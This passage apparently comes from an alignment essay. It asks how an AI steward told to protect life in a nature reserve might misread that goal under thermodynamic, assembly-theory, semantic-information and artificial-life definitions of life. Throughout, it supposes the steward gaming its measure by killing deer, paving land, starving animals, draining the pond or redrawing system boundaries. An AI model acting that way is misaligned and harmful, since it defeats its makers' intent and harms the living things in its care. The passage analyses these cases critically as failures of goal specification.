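Live animals would reduce the total, because they use up organic matter. Suppose that each deer eats 2 kilograms of dry plant matter a day and turns two-thirds of it into carbon dioxide and water. The herd then destroys about 19 tonnes a year of what the classifier counts as life, roughly eight times its own weight. The steward would do better to shoot the deer, dry the venison and store the hay. It would also try to get rid of the fungi and bacteria that rot wood. Plants would remain useful because they make new organic matter from carbon dioxide.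 The best policy might be to grow trees quickly, fell them when their growth slowed and stack the timber in a dry shed, which would raise the classifier's measure of life in the reserve to its highest level yet.

The modern-life classifier would exclude most of the coal, but probably not the timber or the venison, since its examples included roots, sap and dead animals. Better chemical analysis of a single sample might not help much, because a living deer and one that died a minute ago consist of almost exactly the same molecules. They differ in what those molecules are doing. Only the living deer still takes in oxygen and uses the energy in its food to maintain its body.

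## Life described by energy and entropy

A dead deer cools to the temperature of its surroundings within a day or so, while a living one stays warm for years. If the steward's new model described the reserve as flows of energy, the steward could easily tell a living deer from a dead one, but it would have more trouble telling a living deer from a bonfire, which also gives off heat.

### Order kept up by giving off heat

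In *What is Life?* (1944), the physicist Erwin Schrödinger called matter alive when it goes on "doing something", such as moving or exchanging material with its surroundings, for much longer than lifeless matter would in similar conditions. Lifeless things left alone soon reach equilibrium, a state in which nothing more happens. Friction stops their motion, their temperature evens out, and any chemicals that can react do so.

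Entropy measures how far this process has gone. Schrödinger gave the formula as entropy = *k* log *D*, where *k* is a constant of nature and *D* measures the disorder of the atoms. Everything an organism does produces entropy. If it didn't get rid of entropy as fast as it produced it, it would drift towards equilibrium and die. Schrödinger said that an organism feeds on "negative entropy", meaning that it takes in well-ordered matter as food and returns it in a degraded form.

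After other physicists objected, Schrödinger added a note to the chapter saying that for physicists he would have discussed free energy instead, the energy available to do work. He also conceded his colleague Franz Simon's point that the argument didn't explain why people can't live on charcoal. Coal and the oxygen needed to burn it are also highly ordered in the physicist's sense. When coal burns, the heat it gives off carries away the entropy that burning produces. Animals get rid of their entropy in the same way, so Schrödinger concluded that giving off heat is essential to life. A person who gives off 100 watts at a body temperature of 310 kelvin exports 100/310, or about 0.32, joules per kelvin of entropy every second.

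This account explains how a deer can stay organised without breaking the laws of physics. It works less well as a test for life, because a candle flame also keeps its shape for hours while wax and air pass through it and heat leaves it. A hurricane can last for more than a week, drawing heat from warm seawater and releasing it in the cold upper air, and the Sun has shone for over four billion years. Schrödinger's condition about time doesn't exclude these cases, since a candle can burn for longer than an adult mayfly lives.

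Kiefer (2025) accepts this result. *On the possibility of deep alignment* treats a growing fire as a minimal form of life and concludes that life is an aspect of all physical things. If the steward adopted that view, it could no longer separate living things from nonliving ones. It would have as much reason to protect a forest fire as the forest, unless it had some way of ranking them.

### The least heat that a copy can cost

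Bacteria copy themselves and hurricanes don't, so including copying in the description might restore the boundary between living and nonliving things. In *Statistical physics of self-replication* (2013), the physicist Jeremy England derived a lower limit on the heat that a self-copying system releases.

The derivation starts from single molecular changes. A change that releases heat *Q* into surroundings at temperature *T* is e^(*Q*/*kT*) times as likely as its exact reverse. If it releases 10 *kT*, for example, it is about 22,000 times as likely. England then sorted all the possible arrangements of molecules in a flask into groups, such as those with one bacterium and those with two, and averaged over the routes between the groups. For a replicator, the result is

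*q*/*kT* + Δ*s* ≥ ln(*g*/δ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- *q* is the average heat released in making one copy. Dividing it by *kT* turns it into a pure number.
- Δ*s* is the change in entropy inside the flask, including the food and oxygen as well as the cells. Building a cell out of loose molecules lowers it, while releasing gas can raise it.
- *g* is the rate at which each replicator makes copies.
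- δ is the rate at which a new copy turns back into exactly the ingredients it came from. A durable replicator has a small δ.

A replicator that copies itself faster or lasts longer therefore has to produce more entropy for each copy. England applied this to an RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour and whose bonds last about four years. Copying it must release at least 7 kilocalories of heat per mole, and actually releases about 10. The corresponding bond in DNA lasts about 30 million years, which raises the minimum to 16. DNA therefore couldn't copy itself at that speed by the same reaction, which doesn't release enough heat.

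For the bacterium *E. coli*, England had to estimate how likely two cells are to turn back into one cell and its food within 20 minutes, the time a cell takes to divide. No one has seen this happen, but it must be less likely than the spontaneous breaking of all the links between amino acids in the cell's proteins. A cell has about 1.6 billion of these links, and each lasts about 600 years. Two cells' worth have to break, because the surviving cell keeps growing and divides in the meantime. This gives a minimum release of about 42 *kT* per link, to which the entropy term adds at most about 10. The bacterium releases about 220 *kT* per link, less than six times the minimum.

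In *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, Kolchinsky (2024) accepts the general law but denies that it connects heat with the rates at which replicators multiply and die. Bacteria die in ways other than turning back into broth, at a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁴ per generation. If δ is that rate, the limit is only 7.6 *kT* for the whole cell, less than the energy in one molecule of its fuel, ATP. The cell's actual entropy production is about 3.3 × 10¹¹ in the same units.

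Kolchinsky also proved that no replicator can both copy itself and revert to its ingredients at a constant rate per individual. In the simplest case, a molecule X turns an ingredient A into a second X. The exact reverse requires two X molecules to meet, so its rate grows with the square of their number. If single X molecules often reverted to A by themselves, A would also often turn into X by itself, and most new molecules wouldn't be copies. This seems a decisive objection to reading δ as a death rate. It doesn't affect England's cruder point that making a bacterium is very hard to reverse and therefore must release heat.

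On either reading, the steward can't use the limit to tell what is alive, because every replicator obeys it, living or not. It applies to a strand of RNA in a test tube as well as to a bacterium, and England notes that the underlying inequality also covers computers and molecular motors. The limit also doesn't apply to a mule, which is alive but makes no copies of itself.

The equation also requires someone to decide first what counts as a copy. *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (England, 2012), an earlier version of the paper, describes a thought experiment in which a microbiologist looks at every possible arrangement of the molecules in the flask and counts the live, healthy *E. coli* in each. A physicist needs those counts to calculate how likely one bacterium is to become two. The calculation therefore takes its concept of a living bacterium from biology, and the steward can't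 recover that concept from the energy flows alone.

### Power per kilogram

The steward could stop looking for a boundary and rank things by how much energy passes through them. In *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015), the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson offers energy rate density, the power passing through a system divided by its mass, as a measure of complexity for everything from galaxies to machines. He does not claim that it measures life or moral worth.

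The table combines Chaisson's figures with others calculated for the reserve. The range for plants and animals comes from Chaisson's *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014).

| System | Watts per kilogram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 | 4 × 10²⁶ watts, 2 × 10³⁰ kg |
| Plants and animals | 0.1 to 10 | Chaisson's range |
| Person at rest | 1.2 | About 80 watts, 65 kg |
| Person over a whole day | 2 | 2,800 kilocalories of food, 65 kg |
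| Deer in the reserve | 4.5 | Burns 1.3 kg of dry plant matter a day, 60 kg |
| Human society | 50 | 19 trillion watts, 7.3 billion people |
| Server with eight AI chips | 77 | Assumes 10 kilowatts, 130 kg |
| *E. coli* dividing every 20 minutes | 1,300 | England's heat figure, assuming a cell of 10⁻¹² grams |

The assumed server scores about 60 times as high as a person at rest and 17 times as high as a deer. A steward that adopted this ranking would value processors more than people and forests. If mains power failed, it would stop heating the animal infirmary before it switched off the server.

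But the ranking doesn't favor intelligence either. A fan heater that weighs 2 kilograms and draws 2 kilowatts scores 1,000, far above the server. So does a vat of fast-growing bacteria, as long as the broth lasts. Someone who argues from this measure that AI is the next stage of life would therefore need another reason to exclude fan heaters, which score higher.

The scores also depend on what one counts as part of the system. Chaisson's 19 trillion watts come to about 2,600 watts per person, so a score of 50 implies a mass of 52 kilograms per person. That is roughly the weight of the people alone, although their cars, factories and buildings use much of the energy. If each person's share of these things weighed 100 tonnes, counting it would lower society's score to about 0.03, below the range for plants and animals.

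To turn the ranking into an amount, the steward could multiply each thing's mass by its score, which gives its power in watts. Forty deer at about 270 watts each come to 10.8 kilowatts, so one server would count for almost as much as the herd. The steward would also have no reason to prefer feeding hay to deer over burning it, because a bale eventually releases the same energy either way, once microbes have broken down the dung. The steward with the chemical classifier wanted to keep its timber in a dry shed, but this one would be equally willing to burn it.

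Counting sunlight would help the forest at first. A hectare of woodland that absorbs an average of 100 watts per square metre takes in a million watts, as much as 100 servers use. But fresh asphalt is darker than most woodland and absorbs slightly more, so a steward that counted all the energy absorbed in the reserve would have a reason to pave it.

### Goals stated in physical terms

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued that a capable AI would try to keep its goals, because changing them would usually make it less likely to achieve them. Tegmark replied that the same AI also has a reason to improve its world model, and may then find that a goal is undefined, as his imagined AI did when it learned that there are no souls. He argued that the only goals we can now program that are guaranteed to survive this are those stated purely in physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the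 arrangement of particles.

Nobody knows of a physical goal that would guarantee humanity's survival. Tegmark regards humans as a historical accident, and not the best solution to any well-defined problem in physics. A superintelligent AI with a physical goal could therefore probably achieve it better by getting rid of them. A goal stated in human terms might protect people for a while, but could turn out to be meaningless.

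The examples of the fan heater and the asphalt support Tegmark's claim that physical goals don't favour people. These goals don't favour deer or trees either, unless a deer or a tree is the most efficient way to use energy.

The claim that physical goals stay well defined needs more qualification. "Maximise power per kilogram" is undefined until someone specifies which kilograms to count, as the figure for society shows. Entropy depends on which arrangements of atoms one treats as the same. Kiefer also mentions the objection that thermodynamic descriptions apply only above a certain scale, so an agent that came to describe the world at a finer scale would still need a translation, as de Blanc's agent did for temperature. One of the goals on Tegmark's own list is to maximise the share of matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli*, and that goal needs someone like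 England's microbiologist to identify the organism. Energy is surely a more stable term than "deer", but someone still has to tell an agent that maximises energy where to measure it.

A human goal also seems less likely to turn out undefined if it concerns life rather than souls, because learning about energy flows doesn't show that there are no deer. England's microbiologist could, in principle, look at each arrangement of molecules and count the living things in it, which would carry the old value over to the new model. This would work for arrangements that resemble something the microbiologist has seen. Tegmark points out that most possible arrangements of the universe contain no stars, planets or people, and that nobody has the experience to judge them. The steward's value will therefore probably stay defined in an ordinary reserve, but become unclear as the steward gains the power to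 build things no biologist has seen.

### Values drawn from thermodynamics

Some people treat the energy description as a guide to what is good. The best known are the effective accelerationists, whose movement spread on social media from 2022. Its founders describe life and civilisation as ways for matter to capture free energy and use it up. They conclude that people should speed up this process by developing technology, including AI, as fast as possible, and they don't insist that future intelligence be biological.

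The obvious objection is that a tendency in nature gives nobody a reason to promote it. Iron tends to rust, for example, but people paint it to prevent that. England's work doesn't provide such a reason. It implies that a replicator that releases more heat can potentially grow faster, other things being equal. But it also implies that a replicator can raise its maximum growth rate by becoming less durable, and few people would want a civilisation to make that trade.

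Kiefer draws a gentler ethic from similar physics. Kiefer sees an organism's particular wants as constraints on a more general tendency towards change, and writes that "the fundamental 'desire' of life as such is simply life itself", where life is understood as free movement, measured by entropy. Acting morally then partly means not clinging to one's own form. Kiefer says that being determined to maintain a local structure whatever the consequences is like cancer.

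As Kiefer says, this resembles Buddhist and Stoic teaching when given as advice to a person, but it would be dangerous as an instruction to the steward. Tegmark notes that, ignoring gravity, a closed system that maximises entropy ends in heat death, a uniform state in which nothing changes. Kiefer agrees that the tendency eventually leads to equilibrium. A deer that stays a deer is maintaining a local structure, and the steward's makers told it to help the deer do so.

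### Systems that keep themselves going

A narrower answer is to value the work a system does to maintain itself, rather than the energy it uses. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for a network of processes that makes its own parts and its own boundary. A cell does this by building the proteins and membranes it needs to keep building them, whereas a stone does nothing to stay whole. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that an organism has to keep maintaining itself or stop existing, so things can go well or badly for it.

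Kiefer uses a related idea to argue that today's AI systems can't truly care about anything, because they aren't alive. In an animal, the physical activity of the body and the activity of the mind are inseparable. Digital engineers separate a program from the physical activity of the chip by suppressing random variation, so that the program runs exactly as written. Kiefer compares the result to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends on the shape of the letters and would be the same if something other than fire made them glow.

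This only partly supports the self-maintenance criterion, because Kiefer denies that self-preservation is the essence of agency. Kiefer also thinks machines that compute with their own physical fluctuations could be alive in the relevant sense, at least on a small scale. The argument therefore rules out one way of building computers but leaves open whether other artificial systems could qualify.

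Judging by self-maintenance lets the steward correct several mistakes it made with the energy measure. Hay, timber and coal don't count as alive, and a deer stops counting when its body stops maintaining itself. The mule counts because it rebuilds its tissues, whether or not it can breed. The fan heater and the server don't count, because people make and replace their parts (although Sara Walker counts AI as life on other grounds). A virus particle drifting in the pond does no self-maintenance, but a bacterium that a virus has taken over does.

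Whether the flame counts as alive depends on how strictly the steward reads the criterion. The flame helps keep itself going, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it can fail, as when a draught puts it out. But it has no lasting parts to rebuild and doesn't make its own boundary, so the stricter test of autopoiesis excludes it, along with hurricanes and the Sun. That test also excludes human red blood cells, which pump salts across their membranes to keep their shape but can't make new proteins. This separates red cells from mules, which the three features (cells, metabolism and copying) could not do.

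Other cases remain open. The microbe *Sukunaarchaeum* seems to rely on its host for almost everything except making proteins, and the criterion has no threshold for how much help is too much. A frozen worm does no work until someone thaws it. A data centre whose robots replaced its worn-out parts would be closer to qualifying as alive than the server, and closer still if the robots also made the parts and repaired each other.

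The makers would also have to choose carefully how the steward measures the amount of life. If it valued the work of self-maintenance, it would have a reason to make that work harder. Deer burn more energy to keep warm when they are cold, so the steward could raise its total by removing their shelter on winter nights, up to the point where they began to die. It would be better for the steward to count the animals that stay alive, regardless of how much energy they use to do so.

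## Life measured by assembly and history

A microphone does nothing to maintain itself, so a steward that values self-maintenance would not count it as alive. But a planet without life would never produce a microphone, let alone thousands of identical ones. The chemist Leroy Cronin and the physicist Sara Walker treat this as a clue to what life is. Their approach, assembly theory, measures how many steps it takes to build a thing and how many copies of it exist. If the steward described the reserve this way, it would classify things by their history, regardless of what they are doing now.

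### The assembly index

The assembly index of an object is the smallest number of joining steps that builds it from basic parts, when any piece already built can be used again. Take the word "abracadabra", with single letters as the parts. It has eleven letters, so adding them one at a time takes ten steps. With reuse it takes seven:

ab → abr → abra → abrac → abraca → abracad → abracadabra

The first six steps add one letter each. The seventh joins "abracad" to another copy of "abra", which the third step had already made.

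For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds. The index is the length of the shortest possible route, though the molecule may have formed by a longer one.

A high index alone is not evidence of life. A jumble of eleven different letters has an index of 10, which is higher than that of "abracadabra", and a single complicated molecule could result from a series of accidents. Many identical copies of it are much harder to explain unless something keeps making them, as enzymes do in a cell. Sharma, Czégel and colleagues (2023), in *Assembly theory explains and quantifies selection and evolution*, therefore combine the index with the number of copies in a quantity called assembly:

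*A* = Σ e^(*aᵢ*) × (*nᵢ* − 1) / *N*

Here *aᵢ* is the assembly index of one kind of object, *nᵢ* is its number of copies, *N* is the total number of objects, and the sum runs over all the kinds. Suppose a bag contains 100 strings of letters. If they are all different, *A* is 0, however long they are. If ten of them are "abracadabra" and the other ninety all differ, *A* is e⁷ × 9/100, or about 99. If the ten are "ab" instead, *A* is only about 0.24. Each extra assembly step multiplies a kind's contribution by about 2.7, while the contribution grows only in proportion to the number of extra copies.

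### A threshold of about 15

Marshall and colleagues looked for an assembly index too high for chemistry without life to reach. They first simulated three million branching trees of possible joining steps. Under their assumptions, undirected chemistry would produce a given molecule with an index between 15 and 20 about once in 10²³ molecules, too rarely for any instrument to detect.

They then needed to measure the index in real samples. A mass spectrometer can pick out molecules of one mass, break them and record the masses of the fragments. Molecules with more varied structures produce more kinds of fragment. In tests on more than 100 known compounds, the number of fragment peaks had a correlation of 0.89 with the calculated index, so the team could estimate a molecule's index without knowing its structure. The instrument detects only molecules present in large numbers, so they didn't have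 to count copies separately.

The biological samples included *E. coli*, yeast, seawater, home-brewed beer and Scotch whisky. The non-living ones included extracts of quartz, limestone and granite, and mixtures made by passing sparks through simple gases. The team also analysed several samples blind, including a piece of the Murchison meteorite and biological material about 14 million years old. Only samples that came from living things produced an index above about 15. Some of the whisky and a sample of bay sediment stayed below that, so a low index doesn't show that life was absent.

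Like the chemical classifiers, this test detects things that life has made, whether or not they are alive. Its threshold also depends on samples that people had already sorted into living and non-living, so the test extends their labels more than it replaces them.

### Minerals above the threshold

Minerals provided the first serious challenge. Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, calculated the index for clusters of metal, oxygen and other atoms that form in water or molten rock and then become part of crystals. Marshall and colleagues had set the threshold with a quick method that usually overestimates the index, so Hazen and colleagues used both that method and an exact one. They think the threshold would be 13 or 14 on the exact method's scale.

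| Mineral containing the cluster | Index by the quick method | Index by the exact method |
|---|---|---|
| Calcite | 3 | 2 |
| Fluor-uvite (a tourmaline) | 14 | 11 |
| Vanarsite | 16 | 11 |
| Paddlewheelite | 17 | 13 |
| Ewingite | 20 | 18 |
| Ilmajokite | 21 | 18 |

Only ewingite and ilmajokite are clearly above the threshold by the exact method. Ewingite's structure is uncertain, and a slightly different arrangement would need only 16 steps.

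Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024) responded in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life* that the figure of 15 applies only to organic molecules held together by covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons. They argued that other materials have different building blocks and should have different thresholds. They also objected that Hazen and colleagues had calculated the indices instead of measuring them, and that such clusters form so many combinations in solution that nobody could count identical copies.

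Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to ‘Experimental measurement of assembly indices are required’*, answered that the bonds in question are largely covalent. They added that these minerals form crystals up to a millimetre across, which suggests that the solution held at least a billion copies of each cluster. They accepted that their earlier work had called ewingite and ilmajokite "biologically mediated", because photosynthesis supplied the oxygen in the minerals' surroundings. But microbes didn't build the clusters, and a lifeless planet with a similar supply of oxygen could produce them. This seems a good answer, since oxygen in the air doesn't specify the arrangement of a 98-atom cluster.

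Both sides can accept that minerals have a different threshold. Hazen and colleagues even see a limit themselves, since none of the clusters they calculated reached an assembly index of 25, while some biological molecules go far beyond that. But they point out that a theory restricted to organic molecules can't be the only basis for detecting unfamiliar life. The steward would have a similar problem, because it would need a threshold for each material. Nobody could set one for microphones by comparing them with microphones that formed without life, since there are none.

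The question was still open in 2026. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) calls minerals a frontier for the theory and says that measurements on real materials should settle the dispute. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) keep the threshold of about 15 for molecules. They trained a program to estimate the index from the simpler kind of mass spectrum that proposed missions to Titan and Europa would collect. The program's error was about a third as large as that of the best simple formula.

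### Whether the index is a form of compression

The computer scientist Hector Zenil and several colleagues argue that assembly theory has rediscovered the method a ZIP program uses to shorten a file, which is to store a repeated passage once and point back to it. The same kind of reuse reduces "abracadabra" from ten steps to seven. In *Assembly Theory is an approximation to algorithmic complexity based on LZ compression*, Abrahão, Hernández-Orozco and colleagues (2024) place the assembly index in the family of compression methods that includes ZIP and conclude that it explains nothing about selection that older measures could not.

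The same group tested this on the molecular data in *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon entropy and Rendered Redundant* (Ozelim, Uthamacumaran and colleagues, 2024). They report that LZW, a standard compression program, separated organic from inorganic compounds at least as well as the index did. The two measures had a correlation of 0.874. They also say that the length of the molecules, which the theory's developers had not controlled for, accounts for the whole separation.

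Across 99 million compounds in the PubChem database, Rutter and colleagues found that the number of bonds in a molecule, a measure of its size, accounts for about 72% of the variation in the assembly index when both are on logarithmic scales. But Marshall and colleagues compared nearly all their samples within one range of masses, so size alone probably doesn't explain their result.

Kempes, Lachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity*, replied with examples in which the index and the compression measures disagree. They also say that the index, unlike those measures, is meant to estimate how hard it is for something to form when there are no computers. For example, a short program can print the first 100 digits of the number e, but a chain molecule that spelled out those digits would still need about as many joining steps as a random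 chain of the same length. Before life there was nothing to run the program, so the existence of a short program wouldn't have made the molecule any more likely to form.

*Computational Complexity of Determining the Assembly Index* (2026) has since proved that for strings the index equals the size of the smallest grammar, the shortest list of joining rules that rebuilds the string. Computer scientists had studied such grammars as a way of compressing text long before assembly theory. Finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every long string, whereas LZW is fast. Abrahão and colleagues were therefore right that the index matches a known kind of compression, and Kempes and colleagues were right that it isn't LZW.

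Walker's own group now uses the connection in *Assembly Spaces* (Siebert, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), which applies grammar algorithms to bound indices that would take too long to calculate exactly. Zenil's group has not withdrawn its criticism, and *Assembly Theory and the Smallest Grammar Problem* (2026) cites a new version published in *npj Complexity* that year. Jaeger (2024) is more moderate, concluding in *Assembly Theory* that the theory has merit but is less novel than its authors claim and provides no new explanation of evolution.

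This dispute matters less to the steward than the one over minerals. If a ZIP program could separate the products of life from everything else, the steward could use it instead. Neither method would show whether the products of life are what the steward's makers wanted it to protect.

### Drugs, microphones and processors

A milligram of Taxol, a cancer drug first found in yew bark, contains about 7 × 10¹⁷ identical molecules, each with an assembly index of about 30. Under Marshall and colleagues' test, this is a clear sign of life. Synthetic drugs not found in nature are also signs of life, since the chemists who make them are products of evolution. *Investigating and Quantifying Molecular Complexity Using Assembly Theory and Spectroscopy* classes pharmaceuticals as biosignatures or, more specifically, "technosignatures". Rutter and colleagues found that compounds in PubChem, which includes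 many synthetic drugs, have higher indices on average than natural products of the same size.

The same reasoning applies to the steward's bat microphone and the processor that analyses its recordings. Both have many parts and are mass-produced. Sharma and colleagues mention transistors as a part that many technologies share, which gives those technologies some common history. That history runs back through engineers and their ancestors to the first cells, so the microphone and the processor belong to the same lineage as the bats.

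If the steward also used *A* to measure the amount of life, it would prefer the microphones. No two deer are exactly alike, so each deer is a kind with one copy, and *nᵢ* − 1 is 0. Forty deer therefore contribute nothing as deer, while forty identical microphones contribute 39/*N* times e to the power of their assembly index. Sharma and colleagues say that evolution produces "identical, or near-identical" objects, so the steward could count the deer as copies of one kind. But it would have to decide how similar two animals must be to count as copies, and its total would depend on that decision.

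Counting molecules instead of animals has stranger results. Since the formula divides by the total number of objects, removing simple ones such as water raises the score, so the steward would have a reason to drain the pond. It would also concentrate on making the most complex molecule it could, because one molecule with an index of 30 counts for as much as e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, molecules with an index of 15. The highest score would come from a reserve containing nothing but Taxol or something more complicated. Assembly theory offers *A* as a measure of how much selection has taken place, not as a quantity to maximise. But an agent told to maximise "life" might maximise *A* if its new model defined life that way.

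### "Life" and "alive"

In *AI Is Life*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Walker counts technology as life, along with organisms. ChatGPT could not exist without the human lineage and its languages, just as a raven could not exist without dinosaurs and the evolution of feathers. Walker argues that definitions of life have failed because they try to classify individuals rather than lineages.

The essay distinguishes "life" from being "alive", which people usually treat as equivalent. Walker defines "life" as "all objects that can only be produced in our universe", and adds the condition "through a process of evolution and selection". Being "alive" is "the active implementation of the dynamics of evolution and selection". A dead cat is therefore life, because only evolution could have produced it, but it isn't alive.

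A steward that valued life in Walker's sense would have little reason to prevent the death of a deer, since the carcass would still be life until it rotted. Litter such as old phones would also count as life, so a volunteer who cleared it away would be removing life from the reserve. Valuing life in this sense isn't a refactoring of the steward's old value, because its makers labelled machines as not living.

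Walker could reply that a good theory sometimes corrects the labels. The essay compares the search for a theory of life with Newton's discovery that the Moon falls by the same rule as objects on Earth. But that discovery didn't give anyone a reason to treat the Moon like an object on Earth. Similarly, one set of laws may well cover ravens and language models, and people could still have good reasons to protect only ravens.

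Valuing what is alive seems closer to what the makers wanted, since it excludes carcasses and discarded phones, but it still doesn't fit well. Walker criticises NASA's definition of life because only populations evolve, and the same point makes it unclear how a single deer, let alone a mule, could be alive in Walker's sense. A company that tests many designs and keeps the best practises selection, and Walker thinks it likely that larger systems that people are only part of might already count as alive. *The Physics of Causation* (2026) likewise offers assembly as a formal account of "living (or intelligent)" objects.

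Treating "alive" as a quantity would also be dangerous, because selection in nature works largely through death. A steward that wanted more selection could remove the winter feed and let the weaker deer starve. Of Walker's two concepts, the steward should value being alive, but its makers would need to specify that this means the survival of individual organisms, which isn't part of Walker's definition.

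### Information that helps a system last

Another information-based account of life does not refer to history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use "syntactic information" for the ordinary scientific sense of information, in which one thing carries information about another if their states are correlated. Semantic information is the part of this information that a system needs to keep existing.

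To find it, they imagine scrambling the correlations between a system and its surroundings and then watching what happens. They measure how well the system persists by its entropy, which is low when the system stays within a narrow range of states and high when it could have fallen apart in many ways. The value of the information is

entropy after scrambling − entropy without scrambling

at the end of a chosen period. If rocks swap fields, they crumble no faster over the next year, so their information has almost no value to them. Hurricanes moved to other patches of warm sea do about as well for the next hour. But birds that have hidden food for the winter and then find themselves in a different forest can't find it, and more of them die.

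The amount of semantic information is the least information a system could keep without reducing its chances of survival. In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's models, an agent knows which of five places contains food. This takes log₂ 5 bits, or about 2.32. Three of the places are so close that the agent can eat from any of them immediately. It gains nothing by telling those three apart, so only about 1.37 bits affect its survival.

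A thermostat's state is correlated with the temperature of a room, so it has syntactic information. But it has almost no semantic information, because thermostats in different houses would last just as long if they received one another's readings. If the system is the whole house, it does have semantic information, because the pipes could freeze and burst if the heating responded to the wrong readings. An on-off thermostat provides at most one bit of this information at a time.

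A bacterium that swims towards food has semantic information in a clearer sense. It keeps sensing which way the food lies, and it would be more likely to starve if something scrambled those signals. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that information can also have negative value, as it would for a mutant that sensed food and swam away from it.

Their definition also gives a data centre some semantic information, though how much depends on what the system includes. Suppose it includes only the building and its machines. Temperature readings count because they help keep the chips from overheating, but a store of holiday videos doesn't, because scrambling it wouldn't harm the building. If the system also includes the company and its staff, customer records count too, because they bring in the money for electricity and spare parts. A gigabyte of records holds up to 8 billion bits, whereas a bacterium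 choosing between eight directions uses three bits per choice. A steward that ranked systems by semantic information could therefore put the data centre far above the bacterium.

The chosen period also matters. A frozen worm is like a rock over a winter in the freezer, because it would do equally well in any other freezer. If the period includes the thaw, the worm may need to find food, and its senses matter again.

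Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a high level of semantic information is necessary for being alive but perhaps not sufficient, and they don't claim that their measure defines life. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) proposes a related measure for living, non-living and technological systems. Most of this work is still theoretical. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a simulated animal that forages with noisy senses, and proposes using synthetic cells to study the idea in the laboratory.

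For the steward, semantic information avoids several of the problems with assembly. A mule has plenty of it, a carcass has almost none, and a bacterium built from scratch in a laboratory has as much as one with billions of years of ancestors. But maximising it would have the same drawback as maximising the work of self-maintenance. The steward could raise the total by hiding the winter feed, because the deer would then need to remember where to find it.

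The steward could also raise the total without changing anything in the reserve. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that researchers could find agents automatically by looking for the boundaries and periods that give the most semantic information. If the steward measured its own success this way, it could redraw the boundary around the data centre to include the company's billing department and count the increase in semantic information as new life.

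## Self-copying programs and life that an agent can manufacture

A steward that values whatever gets copied with heritable variation can make new life by filling a computer's memory with short programs that copy themselves, whereas redrawing the boundary of life only relabels what already exists. Researchers have written such programs and watched others arise from random bytes, and some of these researchers consider the programs alive.

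### A program that acquired parasites

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, described Tierra, a simulated computer on which self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. The memory held 60,000 instructions. Ray put in a single handwritten program of 80 instructions, called the ancestor. It found the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a free block of memory of that size and copied itself there one instruction at a time. Each copy then got its own turns on the processor. Once the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began removing programs, starting with those that were oldest or had made the most errors. Mutations came from random changes to single bits.

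One such change produced a parasite. It altered the marker in front of the ancestor's copying routine so that the marker looked like the one for the end of the program. The mutant therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long. Its offspring lacked the copying routine and couldn't copy themselves alone. But programs in Tierra can run each other's code, though they can't overwrite it, so the offspring used a neighbour's copying routine. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

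Then 79-instruction programs evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by a 51-instruction parasite that overcame the resistance. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite used its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite.

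Ray had designed only the ancestor of Tierra's programs. He counts a system as living if it copies itself and is capable of open-ended evolution. This definition would include these programs but exclude ordinary computer viruses, which don't evolve. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) describes Ray's later "Digital Reserve", a home for self-copying programs that evolve, in the idle space of a computer network. A steward that accepted Ray's definition could make room for more living things in its own reserve by buying disks.

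### Copying that nobody wrote

Tierra started with a working replicator, so it couldn't show how hard it is to get one. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes. Its main experiments used BFF, a language with ten instructions for moving two heads along a tape, changing a byte by one, copying a byte from one head to the other, and looping. Each program was 64 bytes long, and the "soup" usually held 131,072 of them. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions, so a random program contains two or three on average and mostly does nothing.

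In each epoch, the computer paired programs at random, joined each pair end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and separated the halves again. Code and data occupy the same bytes, so a running program can rewrite itself and its partner. Nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. A soup full of copies compresses much better than a random one, and the researchers used this to detect when replicators had taken over. They made 1,000 runs of each kind:

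| Kind of run | Epochs | Runs in which replicators took over |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a mutation rate of 0.024% | 16,000 | 40% |
| No mutation | 16,000 | About 40% |
| No mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Standard but short | 128 | 0.3% |
| Short, with one handwritten replicator added | 128 | 22% |

The replicators therefore didn't depend on mutation, and few can have been present at the start. A replicator added by hand took over only 22% of the time. Replicators took over in three of the 1,000 short runs, which suggests that about 14 of those soups contained one at or near the beginning.

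One replicator from these runs was a loop that copied one byte on each pass, moving the read head to the right and the write head to the left. This wrote the copy backwards, but the copy still worked because the program was a palindrome.

The choice of programming language strongly affected whether replicators appeared. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, none appeared after billions of executions. The shortest replicator the team could write in SUBLEQ took 60 bytes. A variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator also produced none.

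Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mainly because programs interact and rewrite each other. Two members of the team have since revised this conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) devised a test for single programs. It runs a candidate beside random bytes, then runs the resulting copy beside new random bytes, and repeats this for five generations. A program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes are reliably preserved. The test detects the first replicator even if it never spreads.

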